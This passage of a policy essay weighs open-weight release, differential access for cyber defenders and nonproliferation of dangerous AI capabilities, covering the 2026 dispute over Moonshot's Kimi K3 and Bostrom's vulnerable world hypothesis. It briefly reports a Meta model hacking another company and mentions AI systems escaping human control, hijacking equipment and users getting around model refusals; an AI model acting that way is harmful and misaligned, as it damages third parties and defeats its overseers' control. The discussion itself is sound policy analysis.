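The protection also covers only models already released. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, foreign users would keep their old copies but miss the next generation, and those copies would become less useful each year as other models improved.

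Licences, the legal terms on which developers publish their models, add another limit. Under a permissive licence, such as the Apache 2.0 licence common in open-source software, anyone may use, alter and sell the model with few conditions. Other developers write their own terms. Meta's licences for its Llama models required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and the House committees found that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A licence can restore some of the control that the developer gave up, because only large cloud companies can serve a big model to millions of people, and they cannot ignore its terms as a criminal can.

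### Rivals and many eyes

Open weights can also weaken a monopoly through ordinary competition. Once the weights are public, any company with enough machines can offer the model, so no seller can keep charging much more than the model costs to run. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

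OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so they may not be typical. But its records leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, so the House committees warn that such data could greatly understate the use of Chinese open models. Openness does not explain the whole price gap. The committees say that Chinese developers run at a heavy loss with help from state funds and subsidised computing, and that some copied capabilities from American models.

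Zuckerberg expects competition to do more than lower prices. In a passage that Platformer quotes, he writes that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other". Platformer replies that he worries about someone monopolising AI systems but neglects the possibility that people could lose control of them. Naam's answer is to have different developers' AIs check one another, which is a separate claim about whether many holders are safer than few. Kulveit and colleagues' argument raises another difficulty, because companies that compete on price may push one another to replace their workers faster.

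Openness could also improve safety by letting more people look for faults. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from a group of companies to American policymakers, compares open models with open-source software, in which outsiders can find and repair errors. The comparison is imperfect because, as Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) objects, a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read a model's billions of numbers that way. Huxiu argues that the letter shows only that outsiders can test open models.

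Releasing a model's weights allows more thorough testing. Someone with the weights can study the model's internal workings, retrain it and run as many trials as they can afford, while a subscriber can only examine its answers. However, faults are harder to fix in an open model, because the developer has to rely on people to replace their old copies, whereas the owner of a managed service can correct a fault for every user at once.

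Outsiders can learn more if the developer also publishes how it made the model. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, the model at the centre of the 2026 dispute, but not the complete training data or every part of the training process, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a fully open model, Apertus, publishing its weights, its training code and an account of its data. Researchers who suspected a secret loyalty in such a model could search the data for its source, as well as prompting the finished model.

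### Spreading the training itself

Training an AI model is harder to distribute than using one. In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips each process part of the data and exchange their corrections to the weights after every step. They need extremely fast connections, so they usually sit close together, where a government or an owner can easily control them.

Engineers can relax this requirement by giving each site its own copy of the model, which it trains for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that eight groups of chips working this way matched ordinary training on small models while communicating 500 times less. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion parameters, or weights, on machines across three continents.

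Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time. The smaller number is the fairer one to compare with Prime Intellect's model, and it is still ten times that model's total. Spreading a training run across countries would make it harder for one government to stop, and small owners could pool their machines. But it would not make the chips cheaper, and volunteers would need a great many of them to compete with a leading company.

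### Keeping the market open

Konwinski takes the early internet as his model. Telephone and computing companies had strong incentives to build closed networks, but Vint Cerf and others designed shared technical rules, called protocols, that let any network communicate with any other. Tim Berners-Lee then designed the web so that anyone could build on it. A newcomer could reach every user without an established company's permission.

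Naam thinks AI services need less of this because they lack the network effects that tie people to an operating system, and users can switch between them very easily. That is plausible for someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions, but less so for a company whose AI system holds years of records and runs its internal software.

Regulators can make it easier for users to switch providers. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller rivals that ask, and its Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor. A similar rule for AI could require a provider to hand over a user's stored conversations and settings in a format that another provider could read. Such rules would help people choose between providers, but would not give anyone the models' weights.

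New developers may also need access to the answers of leading developers' models, because distillation is a cheap way to catch up. The industry letter calls distillation a legitimate technique and accepts that the law should punish unlawful extraction, but Huxiu complains that the letter never says where legitimate distillation ends.

In October 2026, Anthropic limited what users could extract from its models' reasoning and banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Anthropic says this reduced how much reasoning others could extract by 90 to 99%. If that figure is right, closed developers can block much of one route by which capability spreads.

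### The American dispute of 2026

These arguments became urgent in Washington when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, as SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) reported. The model beat leading American systems on some tests, and Moonshot planned to release its weights. White House officials accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware. Moonshot had not publicly responded to the accusations by the time it released the weights.

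On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies that stole American intellectual property. Huxiu reports he said it might also put them on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 start-ups wrote to two senior officials the next day to oppose a ban, which they said could give the largest AI companies a monopoly.

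The larger industry letter followed on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the letter, which does not mention China, they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers. They argued that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

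OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's first signatories. Constantin (2026) described them in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* as the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the letter the same day, and OpenAI and Google signed it within about a day. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, and Anthropic was the most prominent developer that had not signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that sufficiently capable open-weight models could help people develop biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

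Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, three days after the letter (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). The White House then sided with the signatories on one important point. Its plan for voluntary government review of advanced models would exempt open ones, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on 5 August.

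Congress focused on the government's own purchases. Zhou describes a House bill of 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, that would bar federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Department of Defense. It would also cover models derived from Chinese ones, so renaming or lightly altering a model would not get round the ban. As of mid-October, the government had imposed no general ban and had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation.

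In November the Commerce Department targeted computing power instead, with a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). According to the White House, Moonshot had trained K3 on rented servers in Thailand, an account an analyst repeats in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

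The House committees published their report on 20 November. They wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also wanted the government to help American companies build open-weight alternatives. On 24 November a White House official restated the administration's "strong support" for open weights, although it was considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

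Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to the defence bill. They had not yet released the final text. None of the main proposals would stop an ordinary American business from downloading K3. Advocates of openness had therefore largely won the argument over private use but lost ground on government use and chips.

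### Who gains from openness

Most of the companies in this dispute would make money from the policy they favour. Nvidia sells chips, and open models create customers for it beyond a few large laboratories. It has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which released an open-weight model in October and signed the letter. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator fund companies that need cheap AI. Both signed, as did a lobbying group they founded. DoorDash, another signatory, uses Chinese open models and would lose a cheap supplier if the government banned them.

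Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so cheap AI models threaten its income less than they threaten OpenAI's. Zuckerberg also had a reason to change the subject in August. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his longer essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both build products with AI and signed the letter, but he does not mention this in his essay. Naam's stake is less obvious, though he invests in clean technology and spent thirteen years at Microsoft.

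OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, because they sell access to closed models. The length of the signatory list is poor evidence that open release is safe, since many signatories would benefit from cheap models and would suffer little of the harm if someone misused one. Neither side's interests make its arguments wrong.

### Release is irreversible

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The House committees compare the problem with Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. A model is harder to find than that equipment because it can end up under a new name inside another company's product.

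Advocates can reply that concentrated power may also be irreversible, since a small group could become permanently entrenched while everyone else waits for proof that release is safe. This is a good argument against a lasting ban on open models, but a weak one against delaying one model for a few months of tests, which is unlikely to entrench anybody.

Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for testing models before release than for prohibiting release. The White House has done the opposite by exempting open-weight models from review, although they are the only models that developers cannot withdraw. Compulsory review could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Khawam (2026),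 in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points.

Naam's exception creates a problem for his position. If he would oppose releasing a model that could cause extinction by itself, somebody has to check models for that ability before their developers publish them. That person or body would be a gatekeeper, even if it rarely used its power.

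### Somebody still has to pay for the training

An open frontier model exists only if someone who can afford to train it decides to give it away. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new version in the billions of dollars. Public institutions have produced a fully open model, Apertus, but its largest version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of K3's total.

Companies also have reasons to stop giving models away. A developer that trails the leaders can use free model weights to attract customers and undercut its rivals, but if it catches up, it has more to gain by charging. The House committees believe that Chinese developers have begun moving from free models to paid ones, and that Beijing encouraged cheap distribution to make other countries dependent. Their evidence about Beijing's motives is partly circumstantial, but the new licence terms are consistent with both this explanation and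 the commercial one.

Advocates can answer that as long as several companies and countries can train strong models, one of them will probably see an advantage in releasing its weights, even if the others do not. But rising costs may leave too few capable developers for this to hold.

Konwinski's commons is meant to provide a developer whose openness does not depend on commercial strategy. He admits that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards new designs and safety techniques that richer laboratories overlook. The commons could preserve independent expertise, which would help outsiders notice abuses. It would be a weaker defence against a company or government that used a much stronger private system to seize power. To be a stronger defence, it would need far more computing power than universities have now, which a government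 or a few very rich donors would have to supply.

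## The case for giving defenders the technology first

A developer can decide who uses a model until it publishes the weights. Supporters of differential access would give defenders earlier or fuller access to a dangerous capability than the public gets. Many would also speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before the threats. If the protection works, the capability can spread later with less damage, and nobody has to guard it forever.

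### Defence without a protector

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the broadest version of this argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls his programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier without relying on a powerful central authority. A country that is easy to defend has less need of a strong ruler. His example is Switzerland, where mountains make invasion difficult and the cantons keep much of the power.

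In biology, Buterin would speed up work on air filters, cheap tests, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that local laboratories could make from published instructions. His later essay *d/acc: one year later* (2025) describes a fictional pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and about 60% of people wear masks when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive. Because buildings already filter their air, this is enough to make each infected person infect fewer than one other on average, and the disease dies out. The 60% figure is fictional, but the mechanism is sound. Air filters work against both natural and engineered viruses and are of little use for attacking anyone.

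In computer security, his examples include hardened operating systems, secure chips in phones and zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. Someone could prove that they are a citizen of a country without revealing who they are, so a website could keep out fake accounts without collecting passports.

Defending against false information is harder because people disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin likes Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, which favours notes approved by users from across the political spectrum over notes that are merely popular.

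He thinks the programme fails if any part of it is missing. Decentralised technology without defence leaves everyone exposed, and someone may use the danger to become a permanent "protector". Centrally controlled defence fails when the central authority is wrong, as when the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Trying to stop technology altogether gives up its benefits and gives an advantage to whoever cheats.

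Buterin admits that some technologies could count as either defensive or offensive, and that their roles may change over time. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that d/acc depends on people choosing to build only technologies that meet its criteria, and on others approving of those who do, perhaps for centuries. Culture alone probably cannot achieve that if offence is more rewarding than defence, so d/acc also needs funding and laws.

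### Paying for defence and buying time

Many defensive technologies are hard to sell because people who pay nothing also benefit, as when a laboratory publishes a vaccine recipe. Buterin therefore wants better ways to fund public goods without letting a small committee decide which projects get the money.

Buterin has worked on quadratic funding, which rewards projects for having many supporters. The basic formula gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, whereas a single donation of $100 yields only $100. A matching fund pays the difference between the donations and the formula amount, usually scaled down to fit its budget. Buterin accepts that such schemes can become popularity contests in which obscure but essential software gets nothing.

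Critics concerned about AI safety told Buterin that giving defenders the technology first would take too long. They argued that if AI far more capable than people might arrive within six years, governments must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his first essay.

His preferred response is to make users, developers, and companies that offer AI as a service legally liable. He also suggests holding owners liable if an AI system hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give cloud companies and laboratories a strong reason to secure their machines. That rule would sometimes punish victims, and small organisations would be the least able to afford compliance.

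If Buterin were convinced that liability was not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. The signatures would cover every such chip or none, so a government could not exempt its own army. Buterin regards both liability and these chip controls as temporary, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

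### Mandatory diffusion

Better defences do not stop a leading company or country from pulling further ahead. Buterin's December 2025 essay *Balance of power* takes up this problem. He worries that companies increasingly sell products that people can use but cannot alter. He proposes mandatory diffusion, meaning rules that make leaders share their technology or let others build on it.

Some existing rules and policies already spread technology or limit one company's control over it. The European Union requires phones to have a common charging port, which makes it harder for a company to lock customers into its own accessories. China has pressed foreign companies to transfer technology to local ones. Limits on non-compete agreements let employees take their know-how to a rival. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to publish its source code on the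 same terms.

Buterin would add a tax that is higher the more proprietary a product is, and zero if its maker shares the technology with the world. He also suggests a Harberger tax on intellectual property, under which the owner of a patent declares its value, pays tax on that amount and must sell to anyone who offers that price. At a rate of 5%, a company that valued a patent at $100 million would owe $5 million a year. Declaring a lower value would reduce the tax but let a rival buy the patent cheaply.

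He also supports adversarial interoperability, in which outsiders make products that work with a company's service, such as an alternative app for a social network, without asking the company's permission.

A tax on proprietary technology would give AI companies a reason to publish their weights, but someone would have to measure how proprietary a model is. The tax would also reward a company for publishing a model that could break into a power grid. Buterin answers that stronger defences make a world of many capable actors safer. That works only if the defences are in place before the dangerous capability spreads.

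### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes using that time deliberately. She agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists hack infrastructure or release biological weapons, but she thinks trying to keep such abilities from them indefinitely would fail and would damage freedom.

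Toner's argument depends on a difference between the frontier and any fixed level of ability. Governments can watch the few organisations that can afford to train the best models, but more and more people can afford to reach a fixed level of ability. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Nuclear weapons have not become easier to make in this way. Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even for real nuclear weapons, enforcement has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

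She calls the period after a capability appears in leading models and before it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that such preparation was a crucial complement to restrictions on AI models.

Much of the preparation need not involve AI. Governments could prepare for cyberattacks by training infrastructure operators and planning how the economy would recover from a major one. They could prepare for engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and funding vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner stresses that she is not an expert in either field and offers these measures only as a sketch.

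Delaying open release can lengthen a buffer, as can better forecasts that let people start work sooner. Toner supports both. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, since OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help.

Toner does not promise that this will be enough, because a new technique might suddenly make public models much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive at once. She is also less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

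### A twelve-month job

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that open models lag behind the leading ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. Suppose water companies need twelve months to replace vulnerable control software, and they start when a leading model first shows it can attack that software. Open models would be able to attack it too five to eight months before the companies finished replacing it.

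More generally, the uncovered period is *R* − *L* − *W*, or zero if that is negative, where *R* is the time needed to roll out the protection, *L* is the lag before open models catch up, and *W* is the advance warning.

| Plan | Months uncovered if open models take 4 months | Months uncovered if they take 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start when the capability appears | 8 | 5 |
| Start 3 months earlier, thanks to a forecast | 5 | 2 |
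| Persuade open developers to wait 3 months | 5 | 2 |
| Start on time but finish in 6 months | 2 | 0 |

Protection usually arrives gradually. If the water companies replace their software at a steady rate, a third of them will be safe after four months and 58% after seven. The average company is exposed for 2.7 months if open models take four months, but for about one month if they take seven. So three extra months cut the total exposure by about 60%, even though the last company finishes at the same time. Starting with the companies that serve the most people would reduce the harm further.

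These numbers may overstate how much time defenders have. A hostile state might build or steal a model, and a criminal might trick a closed model into helping, so the danger could begin before open models catch up. On the other hand, a model that passes a test of hacking ability may still need a skilled person to carry out a real attack.

### Who counts as a defender

Defenders can use the buffer better if they have the dangerous model itself. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed a procedure for giving cyber defenders this access. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* warns that malicious users may adopt AI faster than defenders do.

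A developer first assesses what the model can do, including what others could build with it. It then sets a specific goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who could achieve it. IAPS would judge candidates on how much society depends on them and how securely they could use the model. The developer then chooses how tightly to control access.

| Approach | Level of risk | Who gets access | Controls |
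|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower | Everyone, or chosen groups of defenders who get extra help | Monitoring for misuse where possible |
| Manage access | Medium | Vetted users, such as security companies and software suppliers | Identity checks, limits on particular functions, monitoring |
| Deny by default | Highest, such as hacking at the level of a state | A select few | Strict vetting and continuous monitoring, perhaps in a supervised facility |

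This procedure works poorly for organisations that are important but badly protected. Criminals attack schools and hospitals with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, yet few hospitals have the staff to operate a powerful hacking model safely. IAPS suggests that a trusted operator, such as a government, could run the model against other organisations' networks and tell them what it found, so that a hospital could benefit without having access to the model.

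### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose

Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations a preview so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included 12 large technology companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. Giving early access to even a few companies like these can do a lot of good, because a repair to one of their products can protect millions of customers.

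OpenAI admits more people. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on 10 August, announced two levels of access for approved defenders:

- **Daybreak Blue** offers general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking repairs.
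- **Daybreak Red** offers specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them.

SecurityBrief Asia reports that both levels require authorised work, identity verification, account security and monitoring. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post from a technology services company, says that some applicants received approval within a business day and that requests involving ransomware remain blocked for everyone. It advises companies to get verified before an attack. Earlier verification might have spared Hugging Face its trouble with Anthropic's safeguards in July. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models had refused requests from many defenders.

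OpenAI also lets security companies build its models into their products (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Organisations with no AI specialists could then use the models through these products, if they can afford them.

The Daybreak expansion came days after OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers received the full capabilities. OpenAI said it would widen access through Daybreak.

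Only 24 days separated the Daybreak expansion from Astra's release, and during that time approved defenders had a less capable model. Most of their head start therefore comes from withholding Astra's strongest functions from the public. It will shrink as open models improve or as people learn to get around Astra's refusals.

Lawfare argues that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. IAPS adds that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators appear less involved than technology companies. It thinks the American government is best placed to help these agencies and operators, partly because it has classified information about threats.

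### Tools that serve both sides

Security researchers often prove that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A criminal can use the same program. OpenAI designed GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer requests for this kind of dual-use work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. A request may look the same whether it comes from a defender or a criminal, so the developer has to check who the user is and whether they have permission to test the system. These checks reduce the risk, but a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account could still get access.

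Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of one well-known operating system. A person or machine has to check each flaw, write a repair and get users to install it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that attackers will outpace defenders who keep relying on procedures that run at human speed.

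The dual-use objection is much weaker against Buterin's air filters, which are safe to sell to anyone. It is strongest against models that find and exploit flaws. With these models, defenders keep an advantage only if they can fix flaws quickly and the developer can keep attackers from gaining access. Differential access is worth trying for such models, but money for repairs may matter as much as early access.

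### The power to choose defenders

Vetting also gives power to whoever does it. A company that decides who can protect themselves could favour its customers, its allies or countries it likes. Applicants to OpenAI's partner programme submit a form, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit. Its interest in selling the service may match the public interest, but it would have less commercial reason to serve a poor hospital than a bank.

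This power can last even if open models match each new capability within four to seven months. Exclusion from a programme would then delay an organisation's access to a given capability by only that long. But developers keep producing new models, so a company that always gets the next one several months early stays ahead of its excluded rivals.

Governments could choose the defenders instead. They answer to more people than companies do, and they know more about some threats. But Buterin's warning about self-appointed protectors also applies to elected governments. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret to exploit them, and a government could deny protection to journalists or political opponents.

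Either kind of gatekeeper would be less dangerous if it had to publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and allow appeals to an independent body. Early access could also end on a fixed date unless the gatekeeper showed that the danger remained. These rules would protect outsiders from unfair treatment but would do little to restrain the developer, because its staff can use a model before any approved defender does.

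## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands

Giving defenders a technology first works only if a defence can be ready in time. Supporters of nonproliferation worry about technologies that have no such defence. If one malicious or careless person could kill millions with such a technology, each extra holder would add to the danger, however well the others behaved.

### Bostrom's urn

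*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care. If the urn contains a black ball, continued research will eventually draw it, and nobody can then undo the invention.

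Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He imagines that physicists had instead found a way to make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A scientist who wanted colleagues to keep quiet would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A government could ban physics research or confiscate glass, but foreign physicists would make the same discovery and plenty of glass would remain. Some people would then destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

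The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

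- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

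He describes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table is an assessment of nonproliferation and not part of his typology.

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | Would fewer holders help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes, if the ingredients are scarce enough to control |
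| 2a | Powerful actors have reason to use the technology destructively | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out | Not much, because a few states are enough to cause the disaster |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain by doing a little damage | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Only if most people gave up something profitable |
| 0 | Even well-meant use has a hidden, disastrous effect | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Only if the remaining holders were more careful |

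Type 1 vulnerabilities are the best argument for nonproliferation. Bostrom notes that a technology can be fairly hard to use and still count as Type 1 if it does enough damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

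The other types show that a small number of holders can still be dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union built up about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them. In 1954 American scientists expected a test explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Their predecessors had to calculate whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not.

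### Policing everyone

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks stopping technological development altogether would be unrealistic and ruinous, but he favours slowing dangerous work and speeding up protective work. He also thinks changing people's motives would achieve little. Even halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a black ball would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and in most of that range half as many attackers would still be too many.

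The remaining two are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings in real time and alert human officers to suspicious activity. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would be necessary because a single state that refused to police its citizens could let a lethal germ loose on everybody else, and because states themselves might have reasons to attack. Under the hypothesis, either a world government or one dominant superpower would suffice.

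Bostrom thinks restricting dangerous tools works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are already widely available, so in the hardest cases a government would have to go much further and watch people instead. He also suggests more modest measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. This resembles managed access to an AI model, because customers get the output while the provider keeps control of the system that produces it.

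Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. He doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh these risks. But he argues that waiting for a clear threat may leave too little time to act, since the warning might come only days or hours ahead. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, which he admits would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, the system could require permission from several independent parties before it operated, but nobody has shown that this safeguard would survive a ruler determined to remove it.

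*All Watched Over*, a 2026 blog post by an AI safety researcher, argues that the loss of freedom during the McCarthy period and under the National Security Agency's expanded surveillance was, in hindsight, not worth it, even though the Soviet spies and terrorists were real. Bostrom could reply that neither those spies nor those terrorists could have killed 15% of humanity. That is a fair distinction, but officials asking for new powers would often estimate the threat themselves, using evidence they could not publish.

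### The arithmetic of many hands

A simple formula shows how quickly danger can grow with the number of holders. Suppose *n* people or organisations hold a capability, and each has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

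The table uses a *p* of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, only as an illustration, because nobody has measured *p* for any AI capability.

| Holders | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Suppose that one holder has the capability to itself, and each year has a probability *q* of abusing it to take power. This is as risky as having *n* holders when *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 10,000 holders, the risks are equal when *q* is about 9.5%. Someone who estimates *q* at 1% should prefer the single holder to any group larger than ln(1 − *q*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), which is about 1,005.

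That comparison treats the two disasters as equally bad. If permanent tyranny would be ten times worse than the catastrophe, the single holder would have to be ten times safer, with a *q* below about 0.95%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a much higher *q* might be acceptable.

The table supports a small group of holders much better than it supports a monopoly. Going from 10,000 holders to 100 cuts the yearly risk from 9.5% to 0.1%. Going from 100 to one cuts it by only another tenth of a percentage point and leaves no one who could stand up to the remaining holder.

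In reality the holders would not be independent, partly because nobody knows how dangerous a new capability is, and that uncertainty applies to every holder. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the capability is harmless and a 10% chance that *p* is 0.01%. The average *p* is still 0.001%, but the yearly risk from 10,000 holders falls to 6.3%. Over ten years the risk is 10% instead of 63%, because a harmless technology stays harmless however long people use it.

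Bostrom expects that one attack would give other people the idea, which would not affect the chance of a first catastrophe but would make further ones more likely. Owners tend to give access first to the people they trust most, so *p* may rise as the group grows. It could also fall if holders can stop one another.

A decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that wide access was safe. If *p* were 0.001%, 10,000 holders would have a 37% chance of getting through ten years without one. The formula gives a good reason not to give a catastrophic capability to everyone who asks, but it does not show which capabilities are catastrophic.

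### The unilateralist's curse

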